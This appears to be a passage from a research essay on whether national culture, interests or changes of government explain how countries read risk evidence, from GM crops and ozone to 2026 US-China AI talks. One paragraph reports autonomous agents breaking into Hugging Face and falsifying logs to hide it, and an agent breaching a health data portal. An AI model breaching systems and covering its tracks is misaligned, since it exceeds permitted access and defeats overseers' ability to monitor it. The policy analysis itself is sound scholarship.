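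The politicians saw information about how well public and private providers had performed a service. They were more likely to interpret it correctly when it supported their existing views on privatisation than when it contradicted them. Prior attitudes had a greater influence when politicians received more evidence, although the researchers had expected more evidence to weaken this bias.

Prior beliefs alone don't explain this finding well. A politician who has seen private firms fail can reasonably doubt that one good result will last, but that doubt doesn't justify misreading the result. The experiment also weakens the earlier expectation, drawn from Jervis, that governments will mostly agree about capability findings because test scores are fairly unambiguous. Politicians can disagree even about simple figures if they care enough about what the figures imply.

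AI may be different, however. Danish politicians argue about privatisation throughout their careers, and their parties have well-known positions on it, but when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, few ministers had a long-held opinion about AI systems that find software flaws.

*Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), by Dan Kahan and colleagues, reports an experiment on a technology that most Americans knew little about. The researchers randomly assigned more than 1,800 Americans to receive either balanced information about nanotechnology's risks and benefits or almost no information. People who received almost none had similar views of nanotechnology regardless of their values. Among those who read the balanced information, people who favoured individualism and social hierarchy were more positive about nanotechnology, while people with egalitarian and communitarian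 values were more worried.

Kahan calls this cultural cognition, but "culture" here means the values of groups within one country, in this case the United States. His results suggest that a country's citizens will divide over a new technology once they learn about it, which doesn't support the idea that each nation has a single way of reading risk. Two countries could still differ on average if different proportions of their citizens held each set of values.

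Expertise may not prevent such divisions. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan and colleagues asked 1,111 Americans to interpret a table of numbers. They told some that the numbers came from a test of a skin cream, and others that they came from a study of gun control. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream version than people who were bad with numbers, but were more divided along political lines on the gun control version. Other researchers have had mixed results replicating this, so it is weak evidence that technical experts in different governments will disagree more than their ministers do.

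The people in these experiments may trust different sources, as in the Bayesian models described earlier, so none of the experiments proves that people believe what they want to believe. For example, someone who trusts industry may take more from the paragraph on nanotechnology's benefits than from the one on its risks, and someone who distrusts it may do the opposite.

In the Danish and nanotechnology experiments, more information did not bring people's views closer together, but participants received only a little information in a short session. Officials who read evaluations for years, and who may face the consequences of a mistake, could behave differently.

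### An experiment with officials from several countries

None of these studies gave officials from several governments the same AI finding and measured how their risk estimates changed.

1. The researchers recruit officials with similar jobs in each country, for example bank supervisors, cyber defence staff and industry officials. Comparing American intelligence officers with Indian economists would confuse national differences with departmental ones.
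2. Before showing them any evidence, the researchers record their beliefs about rivals, foreign technology and the role of the state. They also ask for the probability of a precise event, such as an AI-assisted attack that stops a country's electronic payments for a full day within two years.
3. The officials answer for their own country and for an invented one. The description of the invented country specifies its payment system, its alliances and whether it has a frontier developer.
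4. Some officials then read a capability finding, and a comparison group reads about something unrelated. Among those who read the finding, the researchers vary at random whether it comes from the officials' own national institute, a foreign institute or the UN. To avoid lying about the source, they use a result that all three have actually reported.
5. Everyone gives the probability again. They also say how bad the event would be and whether their government should pay for a joint testing programme at several different prices.
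6. Half of the officials who read the finding receive a second, independent one and answer once more, which shows whether additional evidence narrows the gap.

The invented country matters most because it holds the stakes constant. If American and Indian officials disagree about their own countries but agree about the invented one, national circumstances probably explain their disagreement. If they also disagree about the invented country, in line with the beliefs they stated beforehand, national outlook becomes a better explanation.

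Comparing officials' probabilities before and after they read a finding also separates their prior beliefs from their judgement of how much the finding proves (its diagnosticity). Suppose an American official moves from 10 to 30 per cent and an Indian official from 1 to 3.75 per cent. Both multiplied their odds by about 3.9, so they agreed about how much the finding proved and differed only in their prior beliefs, even though the American's probability rose by 20 percentage points and the Indian's by less than 3. If the Indian official had stayed at 1 per cent, the two would have disagreed about how much the finding proved.

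The answers about payment would show how much weights and costs matter among officials who end with the same estimate.

The study would need about 400 officials per country, and more if the researchers split them by ministry or gave some of them a second finding. If individual estimates typically differ from their group's average by about 25 percentage points, the researchers would need about 100 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups. There would be four groups, one for each of the three sources and one for comparison. Few governments have 400 people working on frontier AI, so the researchers would have to include officials who deal with banking, cybersecurity or technology more generally.

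Even then, the experiment could not fully isolate culture, because researchers can randomly assign the source of a finding but not a participant's nationality. Officials from two countries may also differ in age, training and experience with AI. Some would probably repeat their government's position even in an anonymous study, and Beijing or the Gulf governments might refuse to let their officials take part. Diplomats at the UN or civil servants in training would be easier to recruit, but diplomats spend much of their time defending official positions, and trainees have not yet had to make decisions in office.

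## Historical cases: the same science on earlier technologies

No one has run an experiment like that with officials, but governments spent decades responding to the same science about genetically modified (GM) crops, the ozone layer, acid rain and the climate. Researchers can now see how those disputes turned out, but they still disagree about how much culture influenced them.

### Biotechnology in the United States, Britain and Germany

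The best-known cultural account comes from Harvard science and policy scholar Sheila Jasanoff. Her term *civic epistemology* means the accepted ways a country's public tests knowledge claims before basing collective decisions on them. One public might want rival experts to attack each other's figures in court, while another might trust a committee of respected specialists. The same laboratory result could then convince one country and not the other. In the theory section's terms, the two publics would be using different likelihood ratios.

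*In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) compared how the United States, Britain and Germany dealt with abortion, assisted reproduction, stem cells and GM crops. Jasanoff found that each country had its own way of handling uncertainty. Americans mostly let companies and clinics try things and left complaints to the courts. The British had expert bodies decide case by case within a framework set by Parliament. Germans preferred strict laws that left little discretion.

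The United States, Britain and Germany have regulated fertility treatment differently. Private American clinics largely decide for themselves which embryo tests to offer, and many advertise sex selection. Britain set up a national authority in 1990 to license every clinic. A German law of the same year let doctors create only as many embryos as they would implant, up to three, so none were left over.

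Jasanoff saw the same habits in farming. A 1986 White House policy treated genetic modification as an extension of older breeding methods, so existing agencies could regulate it under existing laws. By 2000 the United States grew about two-thirds of the world's GM crops. In 2004 the German parliament limited the land farmers could plant with GM crops, set up a national register, and made GM growers pay for contaminating their neighbours' fields. Anyone who had inferred a German preference for strict rules from the embryo law, passed 14 years earlier, could have predicted the crop law.

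However, Jasanoff described the pattern after both laws had passed, and her definition of political culture includes behaviour, such as Americans' readiness to sue, so Johnston's complaint about circular definitions also applies to her work. Stem cell policy also fits her pattern badly. President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells, while Britain allowed research on embryos up to about 14 days old. Jasanoff explains Bush's position by his need to keep opponents of abortion in his electoral coalition. She may well be right, but that explanation relies on the politics of the government in office rather than national culture.

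Three of her four subjects also involve the moral status of an embryo or the meaning of parenthood, which no experiment can settle. GM crops are the best test of how countries read the same evidence about a physical risk.

### The dispute over GM crops

Britain's early policy on GM crops was fairly permissive. In 1996, the public learned that government advisers had wrongly predicted that mad cow disease would not pass from cattle to people, and had concealed their uncertainty. British consumers turned away from GM products amid the resulting distrust and further alarms about GM food. The government held a national debate, *GM Nation?*, and in 2004 approved one GM maize and refused two other crops.

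The British way of testing claims may have influenced this reaction, since a system that relies on trusted experts is vulnerable when they lose that trust. But the timing points to the scandal, because the reputation of the people interpreting the evidence changed in 1996 without any change in British culture.

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's handling of GM products at the World Trade Organization in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had in effect stopped approving GM products between 1999 and 2003, causing undue delay. The panel did not decide whether GM foods were safe. It also ruled against six member governments that had banned particular products even though the EU's own scientific committees had assessed them favourably. So some of the disagreement was between European scientists and European ministers, and we would miss it if we compared only "American"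 and "European" readings of the science.

*Regulatory diversity*, a review of Jasanoff's *Designs on Nature* in Issues in Science and Technology, says that policymakers in each jurisdiction tried to use the authority of science to justify whichever course they had chosen. Economic and political interests could explain much of that choice. American companies were among the first to develop and sell GM crops, so European restrictions cost American exporters money. European politicians had fewer producers to protect and faced many worried shoppers.

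### A hundred risks drawn at random

GM crops became famous partly because Europe and the United States disagreed about them. A researcher who studies only famous disputes will find large transatlantic differences, even if such differences are not typical.

Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tried to avoid this bias. They collected every list of risks they could find in the research literature, which gave them 11,992 entries. Merging duplicates left 2,878 distinct risks, from which they drew 100 at random. The sample included nuclear weapons tests, air pollution, sake, roller coasters and snowboarding.

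For each year from 1970 to 2004, two of the researchers judged which side regulated each risk more strictly. They scored +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if the two were equal or too hard to compare. A risk that the United States regulated more strictly for the first 20 years and Europe for the last 15 would average (−20 + 15) ÷ 35, or about −0.14. The average therefore depended on how early each side regulated as well as how strictly. The researchers also calculated a version that gave less weight to scores they were unsure of.

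The average across all 100 risks was +0.04 with this weighting and −0.02 without it, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in *The Reality of Precaution*, a synopsis of a later book that Wiener, Hammitt and two others edited, report that the United States was more precautionary on 36 risks and Europe on 31. Tossing a coin for each of those 67 risks would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time.

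The book's case studies are just as mixed. European governments banned growth hormones in beef, while the United States allowed them. But the United States was stricter about mad cow disease. It turned away blood donors who had spent more than three months in Britain between 1980 and 1996, even though no study had shown that the human form of the disease could spread through blood. On car emissions, the United States was stricter about lead and soot, and Europe about carbon dioxide.

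The random sample gives sake as much weight as nuclear weapons tests, so its average would hide the difference if Europe were stricter on everything important and laxer on trivia. The researchers compared laws as written and did not check enforcement. They scored unclear cases as ties, which pushes the result towards no difference. The two scorers differed by 0.10 on average, more than the overall averages they were trying to measure.

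Still, the study is strong evidence against the popular idea that Europeans are cautious and Americans bold about risk in general. It is much weaker evidence against Jasanoff's view that countries differ in how they test and settle claims, because two countries could differ in that way and still be equally strict on average.

### Did the two sides change places?

In *The Politics of Precaution*, Vogel (2012) agrees that neither the United States nor Europe has always been more cautious, but he sees a large reversal around 1990. He argues that American rules were usually stricter before then, for example on pesticides, new drugs, car emissions and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Since then, EU rules have usually been stricter, including on GM crops, industrial chemicals and climate change.

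Vogel gives three causes. First, alarms about unacceptable risks became more frequent and louder in Europe than in the United States. Second, American politicians had often supported environmental rules across party lines but split over them in the 1990s, while Europe's conservatives did not turn against regulation. Third, American procedures increasingly guarded against regulating something harmless, while the EU's precautionary principle was meant to avoid leaving something dangerous unregulated.

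Some of the change came from the EU's changing membership. The Scholars Strategy Network, an American association of academics, points out that Sweden, Finland and Austria, all with strong environmental policies, joined the EU in 1995, the year Republicans took control of Congress. New members can shift the EU average even if no existing member changes its position.

*Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) disputes Vogel's claim that Europe overtook the United States as the stricter regulator. Only 5 per cent of the sampled risks followed that pattern. The paper also argues that Vogel gets the timing of one cause wrong, because the United States had required economic assessments of new rules at least a decade before 1990, and the EU adopted its own version from 2001.

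Both sides may be partly right. In the random sample, Europe became relatively stricter on 21 risks and the United States on 14, a slight shift toward greater European strictness. Vogel's cases are more prominent, and Europe could have become stricter than the United States on a few major policies while the rules for risks such as roller coasters and sake changed little.

The two books' agreement matters more to the question of culture than their dispute. Wiener and colleagues point out that both books reject the idea of fixed national cultures of risk, and that Vogel had once argued that countries have distinct styles of regulation. If Vogel is right about 1990, the European caution that many people see in the EU AI Act is only a few decades old.

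### Vulnerability and the cost of acting

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, try to predict a state's position without using culture. They ask how badly the pollution would hurt the country (its vulnerability) and how much it would cost the country to reduce it (its abatement cost). Rating each as high or low gives four types of state.

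| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low abatement cost** | Bystander: could act cheaply but has little reason to push others | Pusher: demands strict international rules |
| **High abatement cost** | Dragger: resists strict rules | Intermediate: wants protection but finds it hard to pay for |

They measured abatement costs as a share of national income. For the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light, they used skin cancer rates to indicate vulnerability. In the contribution rule from the theory section, the abatement cost is c, and vulnerability is mostly L, the loss if the harm occurs. Where the model predicts well, there is no need to assume that governments read the science differently, because its predictions don't depend on states disagreeing about p, the probability of harm.

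According to Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's *National Self-interest* (2002), the predictions for ozone were largely correct. Countries also accepted stricter rules as substitutes for the harmful chemicals became cheaper, and those that hoped to sell the substitutes favoured stricter rules than they otherwise would have.

The model did worse on acid rain. In the 1980s European governments negotiated a protocol to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels. The model explained the pushers well, but countries of the other three types mostly behaved alike and did little. Britain's environment department was willing to sign, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled it. British officials also objected to the 1980 baseline, because Britain would easily have met a target measured from the early 1970s. This objection was about how to divide the cuts among countries, and officials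 could make it without doubting the science on acid rain.

UNECE (2000), the UN body responsible for the protocol, reported that all 21 parties had made the required sulphur cuts in 1993, although Bulgaria later fell short for two years. But countries that could cut sulphur cheaply had the most reason to join, so their compliance doesn't show that the agreement changed much.

Countries' responses to climate change were harder still to predict. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta report that Ian Rowlands sorted 24 countries into three expected responses and found that 11 behaved as predicted. Random guessing would get about 8 right on average, and would get at least 11 right about one time in seven. Yasuko Kawashima interviewed experts about five rich countries' climate policies. The experts said political leaders had been decisive in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, and had pushed for emissions cuts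 regardless of the scientific evidence or the cost.

A theory of fixed cultures can't easily explain the contrast between ozone and climate, two problems caused by long-lived gases that harm the whole world. According to Fabry and Garbasso, the United States banned most aerosol uses of the ozone-depleting chemicals called CFCs in 1978, and its consumption of the two main types fell by about 45 per cent between 1974 and 1985. European consumption rose by 10 per cent over the same period. But Europe led on climate change, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions. If either culture were consistently more cautious, we would expect it to have led on both problems. Cost explains both cases better, since replacing the gas in a spray can is much cheaper than replacing coal and oil.

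In the climate talks, the Americans cited both scientific uncertainty and high costs. Jervis warned about convenient pairings of beliefs like this one, and the high costs may have made American officials more receptive to doubts about the science.

The model also allows for cultural influence, because Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept that officials respond to the vulnerability they perceive. West Germany, for example, changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s after Germans learned how badly it had damaged their own forests. A country's outlook could influence which damage its officials notice and take seriously. To show this, researchers would need evidence of both the culture and the perceptions from sources other than the policies themselves.

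### India and the bill for climate change

India is close to the model's intermediate type. It is highly exposed to heat, floods and changes in the monsoon, but it also relies on coal and has hundreds of millions of poor people who need more energy.

India belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose member governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line. India's main dispute with rich countries has been about responsibility. The average American emits about seven times as much carbon dioxide from fossil fuels as the average Indian. The 1992 UN climate convention, which India ratified, recognises "common but differentiated responsibilities", and Indian governments of different parties have used that principle to argue that rich countries should cut emissions first and help pay for everyone else.

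At the Glasgow climate summit in 2021, Narendra Modi promised that India would reach net zero emissions by 2070 and asked rich countries for $1 trillion in climate finance. At the Baku summit in 2024, India's negotiator objected strongly that a new target of $300 billion a year was far too low. These demands suggest that India's government accepted the science, since it would otherwise have had little reason to make them.

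In 2009 India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, disputed the IPCC's claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated. Ramesh had an interest in playing down the danger, but he was right to dispute the date. A government's motive for questioning evidence is a reason to check its objection, but doesn't show that the objection is wrong.

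Sprinz and Vaahtoranta write that most developing countries were sceptical about the need to act on climate change. That description blurs the distinction India has insisted on between whether the world should act and whether poor countries should pay. India argues similarly when it asks for fair access to AI. It could have kept making this argument across governments and subjects because of a lasting belief about justice between states, but also because it has remained poorer than the countries it negotiates with.

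### What carries over to AI

The four types of state are useful for AI, but sorting countries into them is hard. India's payment systems are exposed and it has few frontier developers to restrain, so it looks like a pusher that should demand strict rules. But if strict rules would also delay useful services for its farmers and patients, its costs are high and it is an intermediate, which better fits its preference for voluntary measures. The United States has the frontier developers, so its direct costs are highest, but a lead in AI may also let its companies sell safety tools to other countries. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta could sort countries by skin cancer rates and national income, but there is no comparable measure of a country's vulnerability to AI.

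Britain's experience with mad cow disease suggests that if a government institute declared a model safe and the model then caused a serious accident, people might distrust the institute's later findings, even on different systems. The loss of trust could be largest in countries that leave safety judgements to experts.

The evidence on AI risk is less settled than ozone science is today, but governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987, when the link between CFCs and the hole over Antarctica was still speculative. Scientists could then measure the ozone, but nobody can measure in the same way whether a future model will escape human control, so disagreements about that risk could last much longer.

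Outside testers need an AI company's cooperation to examine an unreleased model, whereas university and government scientists could study the atmosphere without a chemical company's permission. GM crops are a closer comparison, because the companies seeking approval supplied much of the safety data.

AI evidence changes faster, too. Hammitt and colleagues could compare regulations one calendar year at a time because most took more than a year to develop. Between one November and the following February, Britain's AI Security Institute nearly halved its estimate of how long AI cyber capabilities take to double. If one country writes its rules in the autumn and another in the spring, they may be responding to different evidence, even if their officials would have interpreted the same evidence in the same way.

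## Change over time: do positions follow culture, governments or interests?

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park on the risks of frontier AI and the need to cooperate on them. The signatories included the United States, China, India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, so nearly all the actors compared here began with the same public position. Gray doubted that anything people can reshape within a decade should be called culture, so he would expect most changes since then to have other causes. Those could include new evidence, a new government or a new technological position, and the date of each change gives some idea of its cause.

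### The United States changes course twice

Joe Biden's government signed the Bletchley declaration and founded an AI safety institute. In February 2025, less than a month after Donald Trump took office, Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. A year later Kratsios rejected global governance of AI outright. New evidence is unlikely to have caused this change, because the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, gave governments more reason to worry.

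The United States' technological position may have had more influence. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, recall that American investors took notice when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap open model in late 2024. Any president might have cared more about speed after that. But the change of government explains both the greater concern for speed and the deletion of diversity and climate change from the new administration's framework for AI risk, while competition with China could explain only the first.

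The Trump administration changed what the United States said about global rules and about which harms count, but it changed much less about testing models or avoiding an accidental war. Tanner and colleagues report that the Commerce Department's AI centre had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, and that in May 2026 it announced more with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, and Trump's officials later announced a broader understanding with Xi about military AI.

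The second change came in 2026. During a safety exercise that July, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, presents both cases in *US, China plan AI incident channel* as examples of the risk that a hotline between Washington and Beijing would address.

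On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Nine days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord, which the Associated Press described as voluntary, covers internal controls and outside auditors.

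The administration had begun to change its mind before the Hugging Face incident. Trump and Xi agreed in May to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The executive order and the export directive on Anthropic's models followed in June. Mythos Preview is therefore a better candidate than the incident for the evidence that started the change.

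The incident may have changed what the two governments wanted to talk about. In May, Bessent wanted a protocol to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. By November he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Keeping models away from non-state actors does not stop agents from exceeding their developer's instructions, which was the problem at Hugging Face. But Bessent did not name the incident as his reason, so the timing is only suggestive.

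Between February and November 2026, the Trump administration became more willing to deal with China directly but stayed opposed to global regulation. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said that people had to be careful with the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times report republished on another website, quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

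### China: the same leader and new language

China's official language on AI safety changed while Xi remained in power, so a change of government can't explain it. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, finds the early signs of this change among scientists. In 2021 Wen Gao, who had lectured the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper arguing that an AI able to keep improving itself would be catastrophic by default. That September an expert committee at the science ministry called for AI to remain under human control. But the first binding rules, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, were about online content.

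After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Andrew Yao and other senior Chinese scientists warned about frontier AI more often and more urgently. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 repeated the principle of human control. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting at which Communist Party leaders set economic and social policy, called for a system to oversee AI safety.

Because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", Sheehan looked at where this call appeared in the document. It was in a section on public safety, near passages on food, medicines and biological threats, and the document discussed AI-generated content elsewhere. He concluded that the leaders had large-scale public dangers in mind, though it was unclear which ones. He also doubted that China's signature at Bletchley proved much, since Beijing had often worried about being shut out of international rule-making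 and signing allowed it to keep taking part.

The order of events is fairly consistent with China responding to new evidence, since ChatGPT came first, then warnings from scientists, then statements by the leadership. It is also consistent with China's growing role as a producer of advanced models, because a government has more to fear from frontier AI once its own companies are building it.

Observers still disagree about how far China's position has changed. In July 2026 Xi gave his first keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the collection by Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo calls Xi's reference to AI safety groundbreaking, and Kristy Loke sees an overlap between Xi's "internal" and "external" risks and Western concerns about control and misuse. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the conference, reports that people close to Chinese regulators still understood safety as security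 and control of information, and that loss of control over AI was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. These accounts are compatible if Xi's language has changed faster than the work of the officials and companies below him.

China's leaders have already taken some steps without waiting for evidence of human-level AI, including the Third Plenum's call for oversight and the emergency planning of 2025. They may still refuse to put binding limits on frontier development until human-level AI looks close. China's binding rules so far mostly concern content and registration, and Sheehan reports that policy advisers often repeat a party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

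The leaders also hear different advice. At the Shanghai conference in 2024, Gao called human-level AI a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wanted research to shift urgently towards safety. The definition of artificial general intelligence matters too. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally define it as AI "smart enough to do human work". Officials using that definition might see enough evidence years before officials waiting for a machine that could do everything a person can.

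If China imposed a binding limit on a model below human level because the model was dangerous, that would show that China's leaders don't need evidence of human-level AI before they act. The limits on foreign access that Chinese regulators reportedly considered in July 2026 would be poor evidence either way, because they could be meant to protect a commercial or military advantage.

### One dialogue, two names

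The May agreement resulted in a first round of AI talks in September, which Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led alongside trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Stanciuc reports that the negotiators did not discuss chip export controls. At a summit in Washington later that week, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and another round of talks in November.

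The US government calls the two countries' AI safety channel the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and China calls it the China-US AI Dialogue. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and the ministry kept using its own.

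Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" describes it poorly. The American use of the term and China's refusal to adopt it therefore don't show whether either government expects systems far beyond human ability soon.

The word "incident" matters more, because the two governments have to decide which incidents justify using the channel. Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's. Triolo added that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents.

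*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November China-US AI dialogue discuss?"), by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes that the two sides define major risks and serious loss of control, then agree which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a side fails to report one. It also calls for more countries to have a voice. Much of this is compatible with Bessent's interest in testing and human control. The call for wider participation is closer to China's long-standing preference for the UN, and the United States is less likely to support it.

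Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA found no mention of this agreement in any written statement after the meeting. Without a text, it is unclear what counts as a major action or whether approving a machine's recommendation is enough human involvement.

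Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. But several people in China told Graylin that restricting chips makes AI less safe, because laboratories with little computing power test less thoroughly. They had an obvious interest in opposing the restrictions, though testing does take computing power.

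There is no confirmation that the November round of the dialogue took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had set it for 27 November. Three days before that date, in the Chinese news outlet Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri was still proposing topics for the next round. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen was a separate event, so it doesn't show whether the round took place. The lack of confirmation is only weak evidence of a cancellation, because officials could have met quietly. United Daily News also reported that the two sides had originally agreed only on a date in the fourth quarter, so a December meeting would still have been on time.

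### Europe's delay, and thinner evidence from India and the Gulf

The EU made its main change in the summer of 2026 with a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which relaxed some rules and tightened others. Tanner and colleagues report that it delayed the AI Act's high-risk obligations by 16 months. These obligations cover systems used for sensitive decisions, such as hiring. According to The National Law Review, the amendments also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

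Cost explains the EU's decision to delay part of the AI Act better than new evidence or a change of Commission president does. European leaders had become more worried about competitiveness, and the delay saves companies money in the short run. No new evidence had suggested that high-risk systems were safer than the EU had thought, and Ursula von der Leyen was Commission president both when the Act was proposed and when part of it was delayed.

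The delay does not show that Europe had lowered its estimate of frontier risk, because a government can worry about powerful models and still decide that its rules on recruitment software need more time. The separate rules for general-purpose models stayed in place, and the Commission was about to gain the power to enforce them. In Geneva that July, the Commission's Roberto Viola warned against a race to the bottom in AI governance, though critics could fairly say that the EU was relaxing its own timetable at the time.

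India's position changed less. Its requests for access and local hosting after Mythos Preview were new, but they reflected a worry about dependence that had already appeared in the foreword to its 2025 guidelines. Narendra Modi has led India since 2014, so the AI record alone doesn't show whether this position reflects his government's preferences or a lasting Indian outlook. India's arguments about climate change, however, persisted through changes of government.

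There is even less evidence for the Gulf. The UAE's AI minister sounded more worried about AI agents in Geneva in 2026 than its regulator had a year earlier. This may be a real change, or it may only be that the minister was giving a speech while the regulator was summarising other people's views. The record for Saudi Arabia and Qatar is too thin to date a change in how they see AI risk.

### Four explanations for the same record

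The table sets the better-documented shifts beside the three causes that can change within a few years.

| Period | Shift | Relevant new evidence | New government? | Change in technological position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | China's leaders endorse human control and call for safety oversight | ChatGPT; warnings from Chinese scientists | No | Chinese companies build stronger models |
| Early 2025 | The United States turns from safety to opportunity | A scientific report that gave reasons for caution | Yes | A Chinese competitor draws attention |
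| April–May 2026 | India seeks access and local hosting | Mythos Preview | No | India lacks access to a major new model |
| May–September 2026 | The United States opens talks with China and a voluntary scheme for developers | Mythos Preview, then Hugging Face | No | No clear change |
| Summer 2026 | The EU delays high-risk duties | None that favours delay | Same Commission president | No clear change |

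A change of government best explains the American turn of 2025, the only case in the table in which a new government took office. The lack of other examples counts less against this explanation than it seems to, because Xi, Modi, von der Leyen and the Gulf's rulers stayed in power throughout. This record can't show whether a different Indian prime minister would have responded differently to Mythos Preview.

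Material position, meaning whether a country mainly produces or buys frontier models, better explains lasting differences. Countries that buy frontier models ask for access, and some deal with both main suppliers. Kazakhstan, for example, joined the American-led Pax Silica initiative in June 2026 and was reportedly one of the 29 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched three weeks later.

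This explanation is weaker on timing. Chan suggests that Trump could risk approving talks because he was confident that the United States was ahead. But the country was also ahead in February 2026, when Kratsios rejected global governance. A lead can be a reason to talk or to refuse any constraint, so it doesn't predict which a state will do. The choice of partner may explain some of the difference, since a leading state could reasonably fear its nearest rival while seeing little benefit in a global body. That argument would count as a successful prediction only if an analyst had made it before September.

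A country's level of development could also explain some differences. Poor countries need growth, so their governments might pay more attention to the benefits of AI than to its dangers. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined this pattern in Africa. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026, along with AI strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the African Union. They rated each strategy on its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety, and how specific its plans were.

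All thirteen countries' strategies got the highest rating for development, but their safety ratings varied widely. Six countries got a low rating, one medium, four medium-high, and two (Nigeria and Morocco) high. Egypt got a low rating even though it is richer than Ethiopia and Rwanda, which were both rated medium-high. Poverty therefore doesn't explain how much a country's strategy emphasizes safety, at least in this group. Neither does a country's position in the AI market, because all thirteen mainly use models that others build.

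Where the African governments did discuss safety, they concentrated on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, and wrote little about concentrated power or the risks of increasingly capable models. The argument that safety is a luxury for governments short of money is incomplete, according to Iluobe and Selvan. Disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are already affecting African countries, and technology companies influence which issues governments treat as urgent.

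The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they are not entirely consistent. The text lists Ethiopia among the countries that focus much more on adoption than on safety, although the country's strategy was rated medium-high for safety and only its speeches were rated low. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said his country's "slumber" worried him more than AI. As with the American and Chinese documents, the conclusion depends partly on which texts are chosen.

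Rich countries also strongly emphasize development, as the American plan and the EU's code show. Because this emphasis appears almost everywhere, it can't explain why India reads a finding differently from the United States or Europe.

Like culture, a country's level of development changes little in three years, so neither can explain a sudden shift on its own. They could still help explain what stayed the same, such as India's concern with access, China's preference for the UN, and the EU's use of binding law even as it moved the deadlines.

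### Does culture set the range of options?

A defender of strategic culture can reply that quick reversals are consistent with the theory, because culture was never supposed to determine each decision. On this view, culture makes some options seem natural and others unthinkable, and leaders choose among the natural ones according to their party, interests and the latest evidence. Biden and Trump could disagree about safety summits while sharing an American belief that no foreign body should control American technology. This is close to Gray's view of culture as context.

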